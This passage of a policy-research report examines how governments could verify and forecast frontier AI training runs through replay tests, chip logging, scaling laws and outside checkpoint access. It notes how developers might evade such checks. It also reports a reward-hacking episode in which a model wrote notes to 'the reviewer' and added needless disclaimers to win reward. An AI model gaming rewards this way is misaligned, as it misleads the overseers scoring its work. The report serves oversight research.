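Replaying ten segments out of 100 would also take a tenth of the run's compute, far more than the memorisation test. To avoid this, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat a segment on its own chips, saving checkpoints closer together, until the pieces are short enough for the inspector to replay.

Since a replay never matches exactly, the inspector has to allow some difference, and a developer could hide a small deliberate change to the parameters within that allowance. This matters if the government is looking for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), but much less if it wants to know whether the model trained for 50 days or 30.

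A more serious limitation is that the method does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data, so the developer cannot fix the data in advance. The checks would therefore suit the example run's pretraining but not its later reinforcement learning. Even for pretraining, Choi and colleagues present their tests as rules of thumb that other researchers still need to try to defeat. The memorisation effect became clearer in larger models, up to a billion parameters, but appeared weaker near the end of training.

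### Looking for a run that nobody declared

Replay requires a record to test, and a company with a secret run would not hand one over. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes making the chips themselves keep evidence of the run. The Chinchilla in the title was an early large language model.

A large model is too big for one chip, so each chip holds a piece of it. Firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, would pause the chip at random moments and copy its piece of the model. The developer would store the copy, while the chip would keep a hash of it or send the hash to a trusted server. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the matching piece and a record of the training that produced it, which the inspectors could test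 by replaying that training. If the developer could not do so, the inspectors would have strong evidence of a hidden run.

Inspectors could find a large run by checking surprisingly few chips. Let r be the share of the company's chips that the hidden run uses, n the number of chips inspected, and g the chance that a chip in the hidden run has saved at least one copy in the past month. Then

chance of finding the run = 1 − (1 − r × g)^n

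In Shavit's calculations each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, which makes g about 0.95.

| Share of chips in the hidden run | 10 chips inspected | 50 chips inspected | 100 chips inspected | Inspections for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 38% | 62% | 242 |
| 5% | 39% | 91% | 99% | 48 |
| 10% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% | 24 |

Suppose the example developer owns a million chips and is secretly training a second model. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, it needs about 29,000 chips, or 2.9% of the total. Checking 83 chips would give inspectors a 90% chance of catching it. At Shavit's assumed rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, one inspector could check that many every month. Checking another 83 would raise the chance to 99%.

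The odds are this good only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips. If the company keeps the 29,000 chips at an unlisted site, inspectors could check every listed chip and find nothing. Shavit therefore also wants governments to track chips from the factory onwards. Fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, which makes tracking more realistic, but chips that companies already own would be harder to trace.

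Hidden runs are also hard to detect early, because a copy from early in a hidden run looks the same as one from a small, legal run, and the company could claim that it stopped there. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold. To catch a run of 10^26 FLOP, a government would have to set the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which the hidden run in the example reaches on day 50. Officials could still catch that run before the end of pretraining, but not in its first weeks.

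### What exists and what needs new chips

No developer could adopt Shavit's full system today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 hardware measures by readiness and lists chips that securely count their own operations among those that still need research. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but they are meant for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through firmware. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

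Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks so that governments don't depend on any one technology: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and other physical signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence gathering. Each layer, once fully developed, should be able to verify compliance by itself. If two layers each had a 70% chance of catching a cheat and failed for unrelated reasons, together they would have a 91% chance.

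The traffic recorders and sensors could be fitted to existing chips. A recorder would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts would check whether it fits the declared job. With power sensors, they could work out how long the declared job should have taken. If the chips ran at full power for 100 days on a job that needed 70, the developer would have to explain the other 30.

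| Method | What officials could check | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, job records and power bills | Compute used and progress of the run | Available now |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Any of the claims, if people talk | Available now |
| Visits to data centres | Whether known sites match their descriptions | Available now, but takes a lot of staff |
| Replay and memorisation tests | Whether a checkpoint came from the stated data | Tried on small models; no method yet for reinforcement learning |
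| Traffic recorders and power sensors | Other large jobs on known clusters | Need development, but could work with existing chips |
| Chips that log their own training | Hidden runs on any listed chip | Need new firmware and often new chips |

Putting the checks inside the chips would give inspectors the fullest view, but chip security has a poor record. In 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying hardware. If a flaw is in the hardware, the only remedy may be a new chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. It makes more sense to begin with devices outside the chips and add internal checks as companies replace their hardware anyway.

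Companies could start on one part of these schemes immediately by publishing hashes of their training records, as Shavit suggests. If the example developer deposited a hash of its latest checkpoint with a government every week, officials would learn nothing about the model from the hashes. But if they later had reason to investigate, the company could not pass off a weaker checkpoint as the one it had on 19 April. Depositing the hashes would cost almost nothing, though it would not stop the company from submitting a hash of the wrong file.

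### Secrecy, cost and scattered runs

Developers have good reason to refuse to hand over their data, code and parameters, which are among their most valuable assets. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would load its files there, the inspectors would run their tests, and only the results would leave. Nobody has yet built one for this purpose, and Baker and colleagues list building one among the main tasks still to do. Something similar has worked on a small scale in a pilot that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group, using secure chips for confidential safety tests.

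Much of this research is about rival countries, such as the United States and China, checking on each other. Verification then has to meet a very high standard, because each side must assume that the other can tamper with chips and that the inspectors' equipment might be used for spying. A government checking a company on its own territory has an easier job because it can demand documents, question employees and impose fines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that protection against companies does not have to be perfect, as long as cheating costs them more than complying. Domestic regulators therefore need not wait for tamper-proof chips before they start auditing.

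Cost is a weaker objection, at least to the cheaper tests. At the chip prices used earlier, the 1,300 chips for the memorisation test would cost $5 million to $9 million over the 100 days of pretraining, compared with $360 million to $720 million for the run itself. Replaying a tenth of the run would add $36 million to $72 million, so inspectors would have to save that for cases where they already suspect something.

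Small runs are much harder to catch. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need about 60 inspections a year to catch a run of roughly 10^26 FLOP at a company with 100,000 H100s, but about 24,000 to catch one the size of GPT-3. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to jobs that use thousands of chips for months, partly because checking smaller jobs would mean intruding on ordinary computer users.

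Companies can also spread a run over many sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognise as training. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training runs, and a company would still need tens of thousands of chips to match the example run. A complete registry would include those chips, and the employees operating them would know about the run.

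As chips and training methods improve, dangerous models will need less compute, and more of them will be too small for inspectors to realistically check. Baker and colleagues accept this and see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments could also pay more attention to how people use finished models. Ansari examined 20 ways to oversee models in use and found that 15 build on technology that commercial providers already have, though none would be adequate against a state determined to get around it.

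## Can a partly finished run show what the finished model will be able to do?

Suppose officials have audited the developer's update of 19 April and believe it. They know the run has used 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer has also told them the current loss. They want to know whether the model that goes on sale in September will be able to break into computer networks. To predict that from these figures, they would have to forecast the loss at the end of pretraining, estimate which test scores go with that loss, allow for post-training, and judge what a model with those scores could do in the real world. Researchers can forecast the final loss fairly well. The later steps are less certain, and the errors build up.

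### From compute to final loss

Developers forecast loss with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to many small training runs and then extend to a large one. OpenAI made such forecasts an engineering goal in its 2023 report on GPT-4, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues note in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on the Chinchilla model:

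L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the final loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because even a perfect model could not predict every word of a text. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data.

Two sets of constants have been published for nearly the same experiments. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from the positions and colours in a published chart, and got different constants because the original fitting software had stopped too early. The table applies both sets to the example run, assuming a trillion-parameter model trained on 57.6 trillion tokens.

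| | Besiroglu and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.8172 | 1.6934 |
| A and a | 482.01 and 0.3478 | 406.4 and 0.3392 |
| B and b | 2085.43 and 0.3658 | 410.7 and 0.2849 |
| Loss with half the data | 1.8744 | 1.7881 |
| Loss with all the data | 1.8688 | 1.7773 |
| Gain from the second half | 0.0056 | 0.0108 |

The two sets' forecasts of the final loss differ by 0.09, which is 8 to 16 times the gain from the second half of the data. Measuring the run's loss after half the data would help an official more than a better formula, because the official would then only have to forecast the gain, and the sets differ on that by only 0.005. But neither set deserves much trust at this scale, because the example model has about 60 times as many parameters as the largest models in those experiments and 115 times as much data.

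A gain of 0.006 to 0.011 would equal three to six months of progress at the pace METR calculated for OpenAI's models before 2026, about 0.022 a year. This is only a rough guide, since OpenAI's figures are for code and not general text.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that the problem with constants extends well beyond Chinchilla. They took four sets of training runs, including those behind Meta's Llama 3, and searched for constants that fitted the data at least as well as those from the standard method. They then extended the formulas to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 for one set of runs and 146 for another. The curve is almost flat at that scale, so a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute. *Ambiguous Fits*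 recommends calculating the range of all the near-best fits instead of a single line. Officials who receive a developer's forecast should also ask for that range.

### Why the loss halfway through is misleading

The formula describes finished runs, so its figure for half the data is the loss of a separate model whose training ended at 28.8 trillion tokens. The example developer's engineers would see a higher loss on 19 April because of the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the parameters at each step. Developers start with a high rate, which makes fast progress but tends to overshoot, and lower it later. The loss drops as they lower it, even though the model is still training on the same kind of text.

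Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*. In one experiment with a small model, cutting the learning rate eventually reduced the loss by about 0.09, compared with a run that kept the rate high until its learning rates had added up to the same total. Even a fraction of that effect in a frontier model would be much larger than the gain in the table. An official who relied on the 19 April loss would therefore underestimate the model that arrives in September, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

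Luo and colleagues correct for this with a formula that includes the learning rate:

L(t) = L₀ + A × S(t)^−α − R(t)

S(t) is the sum of all the learning rates up to step t, and R(t) is the reduction in loss from lowering the rate. Each past cut adds to R(t) by an amount that grows towards a limit as training continues. The researchers fitted the formula to three short runs of 16,000 to 24,000 steps, then predicted the loss for other schedules, including runs of 72,000 steps. The average error was between 0.004 and 0.005 for models with 25 million to 400 million parameters. That is accurate enough to forecast a final loss, but the error is about as large as the smaller of the two gains in the table, so the formula could not show which of two very similar runs will turn out better.

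Another approach needs no formula for the learning rate. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained models of 10 million to 80 million parameters on computer-generated images and records of chess games. For each model, they plotted the loss above the floor E, divided by its value at the end of training, against the share of the run completed. The curves for all sizes nearly coincided, and in the later part of training they differed less than the curves of identical models with different random starting points.

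Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, got the same result with language models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. The models must share the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same optimiser setting for how long past adjustments keep influencing the parameters. A developer can then train a small model cheaply and use its loss curve to forecast the large model's final loss. Suppose the small model's loss halfway through was 1.08 times its final loss, and the example developer logs a loss of 2.02 at the large model's halfway point on 19 April. The forecast loss at the end of pretraining is 2.02 / 1.08 = 1.870. An official who knew only that the second half of the data should lower the loss by 0.006 would have forecast 2.014.

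The forecast is sensitive to that ratio. A ratio of 1.09 instead of 1.08 would change it to 1.853, a shift three times the size of the smaller gain in the table. Bergsma and colleagues reduce this problem by lining up a long stretch of the two curves instead of a single point. They used the method to choose between settings for large models. After 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter model, they could pick settings nearly as good as the best. In the example run, those points fall on 30 March and 10 March. Their test shows that developers can rank runs early, which is easier than forecasting an exact loss.

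They also used a smaller model's curve to find a fault in one of their runs. The loss began to rise visibly only after 90% of training, but the comparison showed that the trouble had started at about 60%, when they restarted the job on different computing resources. An official with a reference curve could use the same check to detect a fault in a run, or a change that the developer hadn't mentioned.

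There are two complications for frontier runs. First, some of Bergsma and colleagues' larger models improved faster than expected on their training data late in the run, while their loss on unseen text fell as expected. Officials should therefore ask for the loss on unseen text. Second, Bergsma and colleagues avoided switching to specialised data late in training, but many developers, including Step 3.5 Flash's, make that switch. For those runs, a small model's curve would help only if its data had changed at the same points in training.

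### From loss to test scores

An official can't judge a model's hacking ability from a final loss of 1.87 until someone translates that number into benchmark scores. The translation works best when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss corresponded to ability even across models of different sizes and designs, as long as the developers had used the same pretraining data. Frontier companies, however, rarely use the same data from one model to the next.

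The connection is weak with less tidy data. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or got worse. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one research group's models and an irregular one in another's. On a conversational question-answering test, measuring loss on code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

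Lourie and colleagues think that better methods may solve some of these problems. Their evidence comes from small models, and a frontier developer with hundreds of earlier runs can presumably make better predictions, but that experience stays inside the company. Zhang and colleagues cite several other studies that found a loose connection between loss and scores, including one by Schaeffer and colleagues from 2024, so the finding doesn't rest on one group's work.

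A more useful method for a run in progress uses the scores the model has already achieved. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 public training runs. The network takes a model's test scores from the first 20% of a run and the model's loss on each of about 256,000 individual tokens, and forecasts the scores for the rest of the run. Across 66 tests, the network's forecasts were off by an average of 2 percentage points. The standard method, which converts average loss into a score, was off by 3.6 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. A perfect forecast of loss would therefore still leave most of the error in the scores.

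Hu and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the input. A version that saw only past scores did well. Adding the average loss over all tokens made the forecasts worse on eight of the ten benchmarks they list, while adding the results for individual tokens improved all ten. This weakens the case for any reporting rule that asks for a loss curve, because the average loss was the least useful input they tested.

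Small models do not differ much on the benchmarks listed, so guessing the average score of earlier models gave errors of only 2 to 9 points. An error of 2 points is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Hu and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters, and most of the tests are ordinary multiple-choice questions. An official could probably forecast a frontier model's score on such a test from its results on 20 March, when pretraining is 20% complete, but the score would be little help in judging whether the model is dangerous.

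### Can anyone see a sudden gain coming?

Officials worry most about abilities that a half-trained model does not have yet. On some tests, weak models score no better than chance and stronger ones suddenly do well, a pattern researchers call emergence. A run's past scores cannot be used to predict such a jump while they are all zero. Most other forecasting methods need either scores above chance or a family of models of different sizes, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that someone evaluating a single run often has neither.

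Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden gains are mostly a product of strict scoring. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model can get steadily closer to that answer for a long time and still score zero. Measuring the probability that the model gives the correct answer should show smooth improvement instead. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measured this probability on two well-known tests and still found sudden gains. They also pointed out that the outcomes people care about may themselves be all or nothing.

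Snell and colleagues give a model a little extra training on examples of the task, called fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed earlier in pretraining, and more examples make them succeed earlier still. The researchers fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on different numbers of examples, noted the loss at which each group began to succeed, and used the trend to calculate when a model without fine-tuning would do so. The method needs checkpoints from only one run. In the best cases, it predicted a gain using a quarter of the compute needed for the gain to appear without fine-tuning. If that held for the example run, a test on 25 March could reveal a skill that would not appear without fine-tuning until pretraining ends on 8 June.

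Snell and colleagues' accuracy may not carry over to a frontier model. Their predictions of the loss at which a skill appears were off by at most 0.1, and often by much less, but their models had 3 to 13 billion parameters and a loss that was still falling quickly. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the example model's loss is less than 0.07 above its floor by 25 March, so an error of 0.1 would leave forecasters unable to tell whether the model already has a skill, will gain it later or will never gain it.

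The best result so far comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws*, a paper by a Stanford group (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). The group makes a hard test easier by giving the model part of the solution, such as the first 30% of a worked answer, or the answer with a random share of its words hidden. Small models that score zero on the original test begin to score with enough hints, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints grow. Adding hints raises scores in much the same way as making the model larger, so the group fits one curve to both model size and the amount of hinting, then uses it to estimate what a large model would score without hints.

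They tested the method on grade-school maths problems with a family of models trained with up to 10^23 FLOP. Using only models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, they forecast the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and harder tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

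This is a big improvement for someone who wants an early warning, but it needs worked solutions, which exist for maths competitions and for many computer security exercises. The most accurate maths forecast also used a stronger model to guide the weaker models' answers, and a developer at the frontier may not have one. The example run uses about 3,500 times as much compute as the largest model in that forecast. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect hints to work for long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, but have not tried it.

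Some gains may also depend on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models of the same size either solve certain tasks reliably or fail completely, depending on the random numbers used at the start of training. Larger models are more likely to succeed. Before a run starts, forecasters could at most estimate the probability that the model will learn such a task.

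Signs inside a model might help forecast when an ability will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines public checkpoints of small models that suddenly learn to copy repeated sequences. At the last checkpoint before the jump, the models could barely copy, but an internal component that copying relies on was already about ten times as active as at the start. In four of five model series, this activity gave an earlier warning than the best possible loss threshold. Researchers knew what to look for because they had studied copying in detail, but nobody has a comparable list of the components that hacking relies on.

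### What does post-training add?

All of these forecasts stop at the end of pretraining on 8 June. An experiment with chess suggests that pretraining loss can help forecast the finished model's capabilities, even though models with similar pretraining loss, such as GPT-4o and o3, can end up with different capabilities.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they found that pretraining loss predicted the final puzzle score well for a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that models with more pretraining improved faster. They found a similar pattern in a language model trained on mathematical text. If this holds for frontier models, an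 official would need to know both the pretraining loss and the planned amount of reinforcement learning to predict what the finished model will be able to do.

That plan can change by a lot between models. OpenAI's o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as its predecessor o1, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They also provide the best public evidence that developers can forecast this stage. Their formula for the share of problems a model solves is

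R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, R_max is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has been reached, and s is the steepness of the curve. Scores rise slowly, then quickly, then level off.

Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on maths problems and extended it to 100,000. The later scores followed the predicted curve closely. They did the same with a larger model, extending the curve from 16,000 chip-hours to 45,000. In three repeated runs, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02, or 2 percentage points. This measures the variation between runs rather than the forecast's error, but it limits how accurate any forecast could be.

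In the example, post-training is half over on 8 July. A forecast like Khatri and colleagues' could then show roughly where the maths scores will be on 7 August. Forecasting before post-training starts would be much riskier, because the ceiling depends on the method. In their tests, calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that led at first ended up behind. The example's post-training is also far larger than their tests. It lasts 60 days, on a cluster that would get through 100,000 chip-hours in one hour, or a few hours if its chips are slower than theirs.

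Khatri and colleagues forecast scores on problems like those in training, which do not always match scores on other tests. In some of their runs with small batches, results on outside tests stalled while scores on the training-like problems kept rising. A model could also pick up a skill from reinforcement learning that nobody was scoring. Their curve would not show this either, and it would be worse for safety.

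A checkpoint's answers can hint at how much post-training will improve it. If a half-trained model solves a problem once in 32 attempts, reinforcement learning can make that success more frequent. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to early checkpoints and finds that the ones that had solved more problems at least once in many attempts generally scored higher afterwards. This test takes little compute because it needs only repeated answers. But Shen and colleagues found that, on the hardest chess puzzles, reinforcement learning could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent before. *No Second Run* (2026) also concludes that a checkpoint's scores do not fully show how much post-training could improve it.

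An earlier release built on the same pretraining may be a better guide. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that the best predictor of which problems a new round of post-training would solve was the improvement another group had already achieved with the same pretrained model. The typical correlation between two such rounds was 0.50 for one pretrained model and 0.33 for another, so the prediction was far from perfect. If several releases share one round of pretraining, as Anthropic's frequent releases in 2026 might, officials could learn something about the next model from the last. They would have no such comparison for the first model built on new pretraining, which is the one most likely to surprise them.

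Officials who know only the training compute could instead estimate a ceiling on the finished model's test scores. Zhang and colleagues collected scores from thousands of open models and calculated, for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, this ceiling was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard maths problems. Ceilings from one period still held for the next generation of models on four of the six tests, with the share of models below them off by at most 2 percentage points. On maths, the ceiling kept rising because developers found better ways to post-train. A table of ceilings would therefore go out of date fastest for the kind of reasoning that post-training improves most.

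### From test scores to dangerous abilities

These studies forecast scores on maths, chess, general knowledge and reading, where researchers have thousands of questions with known answers. None of them forecasts whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or help someone build a weapon. Dangerous tasks are usually longer than these test questions, and a model that makes one mistake may fail completely.

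Suppose an intrusion takes 20 steps in a row, one failure ends the attempt, and officials forecast that the finished model will succeed at each step 90% of the time. The model would then complete the intrusion 12% of the time. If the forecast for each step is off by up to 4.3 points, the median error that van Adrichem and colleagues achieved with hints, the success rate for the intrusion could be anywhere from 5% to 31%. If it is off by up to 21 points, the error of the standard method, the rate could be anywhere from almost 0% to 100%.

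In a real attack, a model can try again or take another route, so it would succeed more often than the calculation suggests. Officials would therefore need to know how well the model recovers from mistakes, which a test with one answer per question does not measure. They would also need to know what tools the model will have and how long its users will let it work.

### What could an official forecast on 19 April?

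An official who knew only the compute and the current loss could say that the example model will probably be stronger than the same company's last one, if the earlier model had a higher loss on the same text at the same point in a similar run. A forecast of the final loss might be off by around 0.01 with the learning-rate schedule or a good reference curve, and by more than ten times that without either. For hard tests on which half-trained models still score close to zero, a reasonable guess for the error is about 20 percentage points, based on van Adrichem and colleagues' results with small models. That is too large an error to tell a model that fails almost every task from one that solves a fifth of them. The official would have no sound basis for forecasting how well the finished model could hack.

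A developer could narrow these errors without handing over a checkpoint, though some of the information is more sensitive than the rest.

| Extra data | What officials could forecast better | What the developer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Planned learning rates and changes of data | The final loss | Part of its training recipe |
| Scores on a fixed set of tests every ten days | Scores at the end of pretraining | Little more than it publishes at release |
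| Results of smaller models trained the same way, with and without hints | Skills the large model does not show yet | How well its methods scale, a valuable secret |
| Planned reinforcement-learning compute, then the score curve | Scores of the finished model | The strength of its next product |

During pretraining, regular test scores would probably help most for the least effort, provided the tests include tasks closely related to the dangers officials care about and the developer reports results from many attempts at each task. Giving the model hints would make those tests informative earlier. After 9 June, the reinforcement-learning curve matters more than anything from pretraining.

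The developer will usually have made its own forecasts, using better data than any official could get. A government could ask for them in writing on 1 March, including the range of forecasts from curves that fit the data almost as well as the best one, and compare them with the results in September. A company that wants to avoid attention might forecast low, but if it did so for several models in a row, officials would notice that its models were always stronger than forecast.

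## What would outside access to checkpoints during training involve?

Officials have to trust the developer if it supplies the forecasts and test scores. To get their own evidence about the example model on 19 April, they or someone they trusted would have to test the unfinished model. Researchers have argued for this kind of access since 2023, and in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's. No outside group has yet reported testing a checkpoint from the middle of a frontier run.

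### From proposals to promises

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) urges developers to test for dangerous abilities during training as well as before release, and to open their models to outside researchers and auditors. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) calls for independent experts to scrutinise frontier models and for regulators who can enforce safety standards. Both papers focus more on the general case for outside scrutiny than on how developers would hand over a checkpoint.

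The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, is more specific. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations and could ask developers for code, training data and weights. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model. If the department asked for weights in April, the example developer would have only a checkpoint to send. But the bill focuses on release, so the developer might argue that it did not yet cover an unfinished model.

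By 2026 the argument had shifted from what a model can do to how it behaves while the company is still building it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an AI safety organisation that tests models for deception, adds that some of the worst risks may arise in internal use, long before release. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators that September, he wrote that they would help assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes", a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

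### How often would testers get a checkpoint?

Access on request takes the least work, because the developer provides a checkpoint only when something worries officials and they ask for one. But officials need a reason to ask, and in the example, only the developer's own staff know on 16 June that the model has become unexpectedly good at hacking.

If checkpoints were due at fixed intervals, officials would not need a reason to request each one. Many laws already use compute as a measure, so a rule might require a checkpoint each time the run's total compute doubled, starting at 10^25 FLOP. In the example, testers would receive checkpoints on 3, 6, 12 and 24 March, 16 April and 1 June. The next would be due at 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but the run never reaches that total because post-training uses the chips so inefficiently. Testers would therefore have four checkpoints from the first quarter of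 pretraining and none from reinforcement learning.

Calendar intervals work better. A checkpoint every 30 days would arrive on 30 March, 29 April, 29 May, 28 June and 28 July, so two of the five would come from post-training. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest category of outside evaluations at more than 20 working days. In four weeks of pretraining, the example run does almost another 10^26 operations, so the results of such an evaluation would describe an earlier version of the model.

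Continuous access means outsiders can look at any checkpoint, and the logs around it, whenever they like. Without it, they could miss episodes like one in February 2026, when Anthropic's staff saw signs of reward hacking during reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The public learned of this on 31 August, from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

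A monthly checkpoint would have had about a one in ten chance of falling within those three days. Testing later checkpoints would not have revealed the behaviour, because training had resumed from a copy saved before it appeared. Outsiders could have counted on seeing the episode only if they had been following the run throughout.

### Who would hold the access?

A government institute could compare checkpoints from every developer and check the results against secret intelligence about weapons or foreign hackers. But it would have to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they were testing.

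The FRONTIER Act would assign outside assessment to licensed assessors, but the bill does not mention partly trained checkpoints. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. The example run lasts 190 days from the start of pretraining to release, so it could start and finish between audits.

Embedded evaluators can test a checkpoint without the file leaving the building, and can ask the engineers about anything odd. For now, though, they are there at the company's invitation. The strongest arrangement would probably have them run the tests on site and report the results to a government institute.

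### Testing the 19 April checkpoint

Testers should choose the checkpoint, or at least the date, because a developer could otherwise offer a copy from before a worrying skill appeared. If the developer had been depositing weekly hashes, as Shavit suggested, it could not pass off an older copy as the latest one.

The raw checkpoint would also make the model look weaker than it is, because the learning rate is still high on 19 April. Testers could ask the developer to copy the checkpoint, train the copy a little longer while lowering the rate, and let them test the result. If the extra training took a fiftieth of the computing done so far, it would occupy the whole cluster for a day and cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million. That is a lot to ask every month but reasonable once or twice in a run.

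The safest place to run the checkpoint is the developer's own cluster. Testers could work on site or through an interface that returns the model's answers without releasing its parameters. However, the developer could watch the tests and learn the questions. Secure enclaves, protected areas inside a chip, could hide the questions from the developer and the parameters from the testers. Charnock and colleagues consider these tools promising but still too inefficient for large computations, and note that enclaves need all parties to be online at the same time.

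Testers would probably have to fine-tune the model before it could answer their questions properly. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP. A thousand of the example's chips could do that in just over four hours, and the whole cluster could do it in two and a half minutes, so computing power is not the obstacle. Developers would worry more about what testers could learn or build with a version the testers had trained.

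Testers would also struggle to interpret their results without information about the run, such as planned changes in the data and how much reinforcement learning remains. They could mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one if their harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks, was worse than the developer's. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that a better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

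Testers can't answer some questions from a checkpoint alone. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues, including that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers. Testers would need to see the training tasks and how the developer scored them to check that claim.

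Testers should send their results to the developer immediately, because the developer may need to tighten security that day. But if only the developer receives them, the government is no better informed than before. Most officials would need only a short summary of which dangerous tasks the model can already do, how sure the testers are, and when they will test again.

### How deep does the access need to go?

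Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match them to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice. They wrote the levels for tests before release, but they also fit unfinished models. The last column of the table shows which forecasting methods from the previous section each level would allow.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | Information about it | Forecasting methods it allows |
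|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Many attempts at each task, tests with hints |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Also see some internal data, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | Measuring progress on tasks the model still fails |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Also see all internal activity and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | Fine-tuning to reveal skills before they would otherwise appear |

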